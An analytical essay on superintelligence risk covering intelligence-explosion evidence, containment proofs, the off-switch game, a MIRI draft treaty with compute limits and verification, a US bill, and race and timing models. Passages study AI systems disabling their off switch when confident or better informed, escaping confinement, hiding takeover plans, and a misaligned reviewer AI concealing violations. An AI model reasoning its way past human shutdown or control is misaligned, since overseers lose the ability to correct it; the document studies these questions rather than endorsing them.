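Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings at Anthropic strongly suggest that AI will soon do all AI research, but are weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. AI has already made research about twice as fast without a matching acceleration in the supply of chips, which counts against the view that chips limit everything. But chips could still become the limit later, and he thinks it "could go either way". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is less cautious and says that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

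Davidson's caution seems right. We would expect to see a single doubling of speed early in an explosion, but also if AI sped up research once and then ran short of chips. Even in the milder case, he expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast, and he doubts that people could handle that.

Which abilities grow also matters. An AI that was superhuman only at writing code and proving theorems would not be a superintelligence, because it might be poor at strategy and persuasion. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though discoveries from it could spread to other abilities. A narrow lead might give people time to learn how to manage stronger systems. It would be less reassuring if it included computer security, where success is easy to check, as with code and proofs.

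People would have to notice the acceleration before they could respond to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. A delay like that does little harm when AI's ability doubles once a year. If it doubled every 16 days, it would have doubled seven times before the review came out.

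### Whether anyone could prove a system safe to run

Even if AI pulled ahead quickly, people might still keep a superintelligence confined while they decided what to do with it. Ideally they would have a program that could examine any AI system and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; journal version 2021) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no such program can exist. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever.

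Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will finish on any given input. If a perfect halting-checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program would read the text of any program, use the checker to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text as input, and then do the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would run for ever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run for ever. The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

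Alfonseca and colleagues show that a program that could always determine whether another program would harm people could also determine whether any program halts on a given input, which Turing proved impossible. For any program and input, we can write a new program that runs the original without letting it affect anything outside, then does something harmful if the original halts. Because the original can't cause harm itself, the new program harms people only if the original halts. Checking whether the new program is harmful would therefore also determine whether the original halts.

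The proof seems sound, but it establishes much less than the title suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but not one that is right about a particular program or a large class of them. For example, it is easy to tell that a program that only prints one word will halt.

A checker could also approve only the programs it can prove safe and refuse all the others, without having to decide whether every program is safe or harmful. It would reject some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one, and no theorem rules this out. The Linux operating system already does something similar. Before it runs certain small programs in its core, it checks that they will finish and won't access memory they shouldn't, and it rejects any it can't verify.

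The proof also doesn't show that any particular system would escape, and it doesn't depend on intelligence. The same reasoning shows that no program can correctly determine, for every possible phone app, whether it will cause harm, but engineers still confine most apps well enough for everyday use. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, on input as complicated as the state of the world, but an ordinary laptop with enough memory could do the same.

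The practical obstacle is more serious than the mathematical one. A cautious checker approves a system only if it can prove that the system won't harm people. Nobody can yet prove that about a large neural network, or even define "harm" precisely enough to start. The checker would therefore reject every superintelligence that developers could build with present methods. That would be a good reason not to run one, but a company that ran one anyway would be doing so without proof that it was safe.

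### Why a useful system is hard to isolate

MIRI's buried superintelligence is safe only because nobody uses it. In less extreme cases, how much isolation reduces a system's usefulness depends on how easily people can check its results. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, so people could accept a proof from a system they didn't trust at all. They could test a new alloy in a laboratory. But they couldn't check a twenty-year economic plan without waiting twenty years, and a system that negotiates contracts or runs a factory has to act before anyone has reviewed everything it does.

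AI research is among the hardest kinds of work to isolate, because a system that does it needs large amounts of computing power, permission to run its own experiments and influence over the next generation of models. If people confined the system but used a successor it had designed, they would have to trust the successor. An intelligence explosion would therefore require companies to give AI the access that confinement is meant to deny, so it is partly a choice. A company could keep people in charge of every experiment, but it would lose much of the speed, and a rival that didn't keep people in charge would overtake it.

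Companies haven't always kept weaker systems confined either, as the July 2026 break-ins showed. Good confinement could still give people more time when systems are only slightly ahead of them, especially if the systems do work that people can check. It is much less convincing as a permanent way to control a superintelligence that companies want to use for everything.

### Whether an AI would let people switch it off

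A superintelligence already out in the world would not be a disaster if it let people switch it off. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that would have a reason to allow it, because it wants whatever its human user wants but isn't sure what that is.

The robot is considering an action, such as booking an expensive holiday for its user. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the user to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the user judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops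 it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6.

The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, even without an order to do so. When the user reaches for the switch, she gives the robot information about its objective. If she always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting immediately, because she blocks only actions that would work against that objective.

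### When the incentive disappears

The incentive to wait disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value. A robot that is sure the action is worth +10 gets 10 whether it acts or waits. If there is even a small chance that the user will stop it by mistake, it does better by disabling the switch.

More often the robot will be fairly confident and the user fairly reliable. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +10, with a 5% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8.5 on average, and waiting is better only if the user judges correctly more than about 90% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure, the user has to be right more than 98% of the time. A superintelligence would often have good grounds for such confidence, and people would often be poor judges of its plans. AI's incentive to defer is therefore likely to weaken as it gets more capable, when people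 would most need it to defer.

Making the robot less certain also has a drawback. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to defer but is too inefficient to be useful. A household robot that asked before opening each drawer would be perfectly obedient, but so inefficient that its owner would soon replace it.

Even a user who never reasons badly may not be enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI can have a reason to disable the switch although the human is perfectly rational. Imagine an AI that plans changes to an electricity grid, and an engineer who can stop it:

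- Half of the changes are routine and worth +10 whatever else is going on.
- The other half are delicate, worth +10 normally but −20 if a repair crew is on the line.
- Only the AI can tell which changes are routine, and only the engineer knows when a crew is out, which is half the time.

When a crew is out, the engineer should stop every change she is asked about, because letting them all through would give an average result of -5. If the AI always waits for her, the average result is therefore +5. If it waits only when the change is delicate and overrides her when it is routine, the average is +7.5. The AI does better by sometimes taking the decision away from her, even though it has exactly the same goals as she does and she makes no mistakes.

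The AI could avoid this by telling her which changes are routine, if she could understand and trust the explanation. That may be possible with a power grid, but people dealing with a superintelligence could be like Conitzer's ants, unable to understand the facts that would justify leaving the switch alone.

A more basic limit is that the robot in the game already wants what its user wants. An AI that wants only to make paperclips learns nothing about paperclips when someone tries to switch it off, so that person's judgement gives it no reason to defer. The game shows that developers could aim for a system that treats human objections as evidence that it may be wrong, but it doesn't solve the problem of misaligned AI. Developers would still have to train a system to have that attitude and to keep it as it learned more.

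### What people would need to have ready

Even a working off switch is no help if people are too afraid to use it. If AI ran hospitals, payments and the power supply, an official who shut it down on a false alarm could cause many deaths. She would therefore want strong evidence of danger first, which a system planning a takeover would try to hide.

Nearly everything that could help people regain control would have to exist before they lost it. Developers would have to make AI willing to defer to humans before it became too late to correct their mistakes. Hospitals would need a way to keep running without AI, and somebody would need to know where the important systems were. If chips are the bottleneck, limits on computing power could also slow an intelligence explosion, but only if governments had set them in time.

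So probably only action taken beforehand can work, if "action" includes this kind of preparation. It is much less certain that the only useful action is to avoid building superintelligence. If *r* is below 1, people might have years to work with systems slightly more capable than themselves and learn which safeguards hold. But a government that counted on those years would be taking a large risk, because the same data can support an *r* of 0.8 or 2.1.

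## What preventing superintelligence would require

A law that only forbade superintelligence would apply too late, because nobody can reliably predict an AI system's capabilities before training it. Preemptive containment therefore has to stop AI development well short of superintelligence, and each government has to be able to check that the others have stopped.

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty by four researchers at MIRI, presented in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its fifteen articles are written for a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus, and a technical body would handle day-to-day operations. Private owners could keep their chips, and people could go on using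 existing AI services. The numbers in the draft are best guesses that governments would have to revise.

### Limits on training

The treaty would sort training by how much computing it uses.

| Kind of training | Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
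| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause. It could also allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

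The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by then. Many of these are free to download and governments could not take them back, so the treaty limits further training of them.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI can do, but they settled on limiting the computing that goes into it because inspectors can measure that in advance. They set the limit below the level at which they expected danger, to leave a margin for error.

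### How large a cluster inspectors would have to find

The treaty counts chips in H100-equivalents. The H100, an Nvidia chip, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at the treaty's standard precision. Training never reaches that maximum. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand chips would do 4 × 10¹⁷ a second and reach 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Sixteen chips would need about five years.

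| Chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Very difficult |

The last column is based on the judgement of Scher and colleagues, who would require anyone with a connected cluster of more than 16 chips to declare it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Smaller clusters could stay undeclared because a forbidden run on them would take years. The draft's estimate for 16 chips is two years, not five, because it is based on less precise arithmetic, which the chips can do faster, and on chips running at half their maximum speed.

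A hidden cluster of a thousand chips, which could finish a forbidden run in a month, is more worrying. At the same price per chip, it would cost about $31 million, which many companies could afford. Its chips would draw only about 0.7 megawatts, compared with 70 megawatts for 100,000 chips.

With the training methods of 2025, one such run probably wouldn't produce anything dangerous, because the limit includes a margin. A run a hundred times as large would take the same cluster about eight years, or 10,000 chips about nine and a half months. Inspectors could therefore miss a few clusters of a thousand chips without immediate disaster, as long as training methods didn't improve much.

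### Registering chips and tracking new ones

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip threshold, move it to a monitored site and give the technical body a register of the chips. The country would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as scrap.

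The search would start with the largest clusters. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of big data centres. To find smaller ones, officials would need sales records, interviews with technicians, informers and undercover attempts to buy chips. Smuggling makes this harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

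Their timetable would put every cluster above 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. It allows two years for the rest, although their treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for everything. At the speed assumed above, 50 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 19 months, possibly before anyone had registered them.

New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Only ASML makes the machines that print them, and two or three other companies make most of the special memory they need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty generally couldn't buy the chips or the machines, which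 would give them a reason to join.

Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers a precedent. China's own chip industry is also growing, so the supply chain will likely become harder to monitor the longer governments wait.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Declared data centres would still run existing models, so inspectors would need to tell running a model from training a new one. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does, so slow cables between the chips would let a data centre run models but not train them. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the owner's declared work to check that the results matched. If these checks didn't give enough assurance, the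 owner would have to switch the chips off.

Chips that report their own activity would make inspections less intrusive, but current ones aren't secure enough to stop a government from cheating. Scher and colleagues think secure versions are two to five years away, so inspectors would have to be on site at first. Military and intelligence data centres could get less physical inspection because their owners might not accept more, but a government would be most likely to hide a project there.

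This part of the draft is already out of date. In August 2025, it wasn't clear that existing AI could do much to advance AI research. According to the draft, once a model could substantially automate that research, governments would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the best models are close to that point or past it. If governments signed the treaty today, inspectors would probably need to see what the strongest AI systems were working on or have their owners shut them down.

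### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, because researchers keep finding better methods. Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty begins. After five years of progress at that rate, it would take 1/243 as much, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which the treaty requires any monitoring. Sixteen chips could then do the training in about a week instead of five years, and four chips could do it in a month.

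The limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year to give the same protection, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. They would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

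The treaty's margin has already shrunk. If training methods kept improving at the historical rate, they became a little over four times as efficient between August 2025 and December 2026. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP today would then produce about the same ability as a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP did in August 2025, which is more compute than DeepSeek-V3 used.

The technical body could lower the computing limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Lower limits also wouldn't stop AI methods from improving, so a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as computing.

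### Which research the treaty would restrict

The draft lists four kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- ways to train AI across scattered clusters or otherwise evade the computing limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

If developers could train a model across hundreds of small clusters in different places, the 16-chip rule would be useless. More efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide by reducing its electricity use. The technical body would decide which projects to ban outright and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

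That boundary is much harder to draw than a limit in FLOP. A team that finds a more efficient way to train a medical model may also have found a better way to train a general one.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite American nuclear law, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. AI research would be harder to keep secret, since thousands of people already know how to do it and have published much of it.

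### How governments could check a research ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 measures that could help governments check or support a research ban. Governments could use whistleblowers, spying, search warrants and interviews with researchers to detect secret projects. At companies that declared themselves, auditors could work on site and AI systems could screen all code for forbidden research. Inspectors could also monitor declared chips, and governments could try to stop the spread of models that can do AI research.

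Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help most in detecting secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Detection would be easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the best AI.

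Most of those people would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, even 10% of the effort would improve methods by only about 12% a year, and the computing needed for a given ability would fall by about 42% in five years instead of by more than 99%. Progress would probably slow less than that if the people who continued were unusually good or had AI to help them.

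The ban would be weakest against small experiments. A 2025 study found that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. That is less than half the number the treaty would let anyone own undeclared, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small in the world.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers with eight chips would eventually need a much bigger cluster to find out which of their ideas work at scale. If they used a declared cluster, inspectors could examine the training code for methods that nobody had published or approved.

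This check fails if the researchers have a large data centre that nobody else knows about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do the research. A secret project today needs human experts, who might talk to an intelligence agency or their families. If AI could replace those experts, the project would need only chips, a capable model and a few people to maintain them, so whistleblowers and interviews would reveal much less.

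An AI that reviews a company's code could miss a violation because someone had tricked it, or conceal one because it was misaligned. Governments could also misuse the whole system to spy on political opponents or suppress legitimate research.

Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify a ban. The ban could probably slow research a great deal, since companies couldn't openly hire or raise money for forbidden work. But it is unlikely to completely stop methods from improving, so the computing limits would still have to fall over time.

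### Inspections and the response to violations

If a country suspected another of cheating, it could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

A serious flaw in the draft is that the Council must agree unanimously to each inspection. The United States and China, the two countries most able to run a secret project, could therefore each block any inspection of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as Scher notes, gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though nobody has ever asked for one.

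The two powers would therefore depend heavily on their own intelligence agencies. The treaty would forbid countries, as nuclear arms treaties have, to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring or to hide activities from them. It would also protect whistleblowers.

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP before the explanation was due. If the Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

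As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. That member would need credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence or was breaking the main limits. The target could be a country that had never signed. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could again block a finding against itself.

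### When the halt could end

The treaty has no end date and sets no test for lifting the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions. Alignment researchers would have solved problems for years, and experts would agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would have strong controls against misuse, and a single project under global monitoring would carry out development. They think this could take decades.

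Both the United States and China would have to agree to any amendment, so either could keep the halt in place against the other's wishes. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack its data centres if it then tried to build superintelligence.

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, sets only two conditions for lifting a prohibition on developing superintelligence: wide agreement among scientists that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres, quotes both conditions and names the AI pioneers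 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among those who called for the prohibition.

Under the Statement, proof of safety would not be enough. People could refuse a superintelligence they believed to be safe, perhaps because they agreed with Sparrow that even a kind one would be their master. But the Statement doesn't define a consensus or name anyone to decide when one exists.

MIRI's requirement of a long record of success is easier to check. But MIRI also believes many of the important problems don't appear in systems too weak to take over. If so, years of success with weaker systems couldn't fully show that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments would still be taking a risk when they ended the halt.

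### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Countries that joined a treaty would need laws to enforce it at home. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not become law. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), the bill would permanently prohibit any AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

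The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had made safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, compares this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies that violated it.

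Another clause would commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls. This clause is essential because American law alone would leave foreign developers free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Whether the bill would ban existing AI

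Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that Sanders' bill would outlaw systems companies already have. He objects mainly to its separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one.

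The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them. A court might decide that "automate" means doing the whole process without people, which no system can yet do. But the best models would probably still qualify under "greatly accelerate" if METR is right that AI is the main reason Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed.

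Other listed traits include the ability to deceive people and to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. The July 2026 break-ins make it hard to deny that some existing models can hack in this way. Schlangen quotes the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models can do this and can automate research to build smarter AI.

The criticism is therefore right about the ban on precursors but much weaker against the definition of superintelligence. Current models beat skilled people at many tasks but do badly at others that need judgement, and none has demonstrated an ability to disempower humanity. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence more broadly than news reports of the bill do, because it includes AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Some current models might meet that broader definition.

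Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and its text is consistent with this. A program that only reads X-rays would have none of the forbidden traits. But the ban on precursors would make the approval process almost pointless for general-purpose models, because a model capable enough to need the new department's approval would probably have at least one of those traits.

The sponsors' summary says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to repair their models rather than destroy them. Nobody knows how to remove such capabilities reliably. Scher finds that all current methods of making a model unable or unwilling to do AI research have significant robustness problems.

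A law may have good reason to cover existing AI. The MIRI treaty also sets its limit below what many existing models used, because a ban that took effect only at superintelligence would be too late. But the treaty lets people keep running old models, whereas the wording Reason quotes would make it illegal to possess them.

Under the treaty's limits, developers can also tell before they start a training run whether it is legal. Under the bill, a company might learn only after training that its model had a forbidden trait, and it could still face criminal charges because the penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Congress could fix much of this by applying the ban only to new systems and adding a FLOP limit.

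### What would have to be true at the same time

To prevent superintelligence for as long as it remained unsafe, all of these conditions would have to hold together:

- The United States and China both take part, and together they can persuade or stop every other country able to build it.
- Inspectors find every hidden cluster large enough for dangerous training before its owners can finish, including clusters that a government is hiding.
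- New chips and the machines that make them stay within the monitored supply chain.
- Inspectors can tell permitted uses of declared chips from forbidden training and research, even in military data centres.
- Research slows so much that dangerous training never fits on the 16 chips that anyone may own without declaring them, or governments keep lowering that number and can enforce it.
- Nobody uses existing AI models on hidden chips to continue the research.
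- Powerful AI goes on needing large numbers of specialised chips, and no new approach makes ordinary computers enough.
- Governments respond to a violation faster than the violator can finish, and neither the United States nor China uses its veto to protect its own project.
- The halt survives changes of government for what could be decades, until there is good evidence that people can build superintelligence safely.

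## Whether prevention would work, what it would cost, and the alternatives

A treaty against superintelligence can last only if the United States and China would rather stop together than race. That depends on what each would gain by winning, and on how dangerous each thinks superintelligence is.

### Why neither side wants to stop alone

Suppose each country can either race to build superintelligence or stop. Being first is worth 100 to a country, and being left behind is worth 20. If both race, each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect 60. If both stop, neither gains on the other, which is also worth 60 to each. But whoever builds a superintelligence risks a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. The table shows what one country can expect at two levels of that risk.

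| | 10% risk of disaster | 50% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other stops | 90 | 50 |
| Both stop | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 54 | 30 |
| It stops and the other races | 18 | 10 |

With a 10% risk, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer stopping together to racing together. With a 50% risk, a country does better by racing only if its rival also races, so both would stop if each could be sure that the other had. In this example, the incentives change at a risk of 40%. A close race would probably also raise the risk, since hurried developers test less.

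Companies face the same problem, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out after the July break-ins. OpenAI paused its own model training because of the Hugging Face breach, but a company that paused for long would lose customers and staff to its rivals. The prize is also enormous. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, it spoke of a potential market of $30 trillion, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

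Inspections would let each country see whether the other had stopped. They would be enough if the risk were 50%, because neither country would want to race alone. At a 10% risk, each would still be tempted to cheat, so cheating would also have to be unprofitable. If sanctions reduced a cheater's payoff to 30 when it was caught, a country would do better to keep its word as long as inspectors had a better than even chance of catching it in time.

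But inspections can't change how dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is. A government that saw no risk would expect a payoff of 60 from either a race or a treaty, so it would have no reason to sign. Supporters of prevention therefore have to persuade governments that loss of control is likely and irreversible. If people could correct a superintelligence after building it, a halt would sacrifice a lot for little benefit.

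### Where the two governments stand

President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). On 29 September he and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and report to a board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

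Congress may want to go further once Democrats take control in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that Democrats could pass an AI bill but that the White House might not welcome it.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, sounds more worried. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The report mentions no limits on training or chips. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for all AI, so his call for more cooperation on "super intelligence" is weak evidence of how he views the systems that MIRI fears.

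In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It is unclear how much they added in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement there on basic safety measures, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention one. On the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

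The two countries are also still competing over chips. The United States tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China shortly before the meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

A channel for reporting accidents is a modest start, but arms control has begun that way before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their long-range missiles nine years later, in 1972. A similar delay would be far too long if AI's abilities keep growing at their current pace.

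### What a year of delay would cost

Bostrom did more than almost anyone to spread the worry about superintelligence, but he now stresses that people will also die if it is delayed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence might be able to cure both.

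About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths. Counting only people now alive, delaying it by a year would then save about as many lives as it lost if the delay cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If a year of safety research cut the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save about 82 million lives on average, more than the 62 million lost to the delay. If it cut the risk only to 9.5%, it would save about 41 million, fewer than the delay would lose.

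The longer a delay lasts, the more it has to reduce the risk to be worthwhile, because more people die in the meantime. About 7% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and counts only people now alive should therefore reject such a delay, even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe.

In his own calculation, Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once and otherwise brings that lower death rate, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

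This figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and even MIRI doesn't want to rule out superintelligence forever. When people can choose the date, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years. It can be much longer if the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. Fast research soon leaves little to gain from waiting longer, and there is little point in waiting at all if research achieves almost nothing.

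For many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn most from studying the finished system. This assumes that people could control the system while they studied it. If a superintelligence could escape from the laboratory, the pause would come too late. The July break-ins are a bad sign for that assumption because they happened during testing.

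The model also leaves out subordination, so a superintelligence that kept people alive for 1,400 years, but entirely at its own discretion, would count as a complete success.

Supporters of a halt can also reply that people could get some of the benefits without superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty would not restrict existing AI or research on drug discovery. Bostrom accepts that better medicine would make waiting less harmful. He estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%, a 50-year delay would bring no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does now.

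### How future generations change the answer

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Suppose there would be 100 future people for each person alive today, and we count them all equally. The loss from extinction would then be 101 times as large, while a year's delay would still result in 62 million deaths. The reduction in extinction risk needed for a year's delay to break even falls from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.0074.

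This greatly affects how long people should wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting another year makes sense as long as the expected benefit exceeds the harm from the delay.

| What counts | Best delay | Risk accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 10 years | 7% |
| Future people as well | 54 years | 0.07% |
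| Future people, plus a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 28 years | 1% |

The last row assumes that superintelligence would end the other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so a long delay leaves everyone exposed to them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs similar dangers for humanity as a whole and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational, and that selfish actors should accept a higher risk. Counting future people therefore supports a much longer delay than Bostrom's, but not an endless one if research keeps making superintelligence safer.

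Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist and leaves the wider question for later work. Häggström, a long-time admirer of Bostrom, calls the case for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. Even someone who cares only about living people might want to wait longer than is optimal in Bostrom's model. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader noted that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. The reply was that concern for children does favour waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying.

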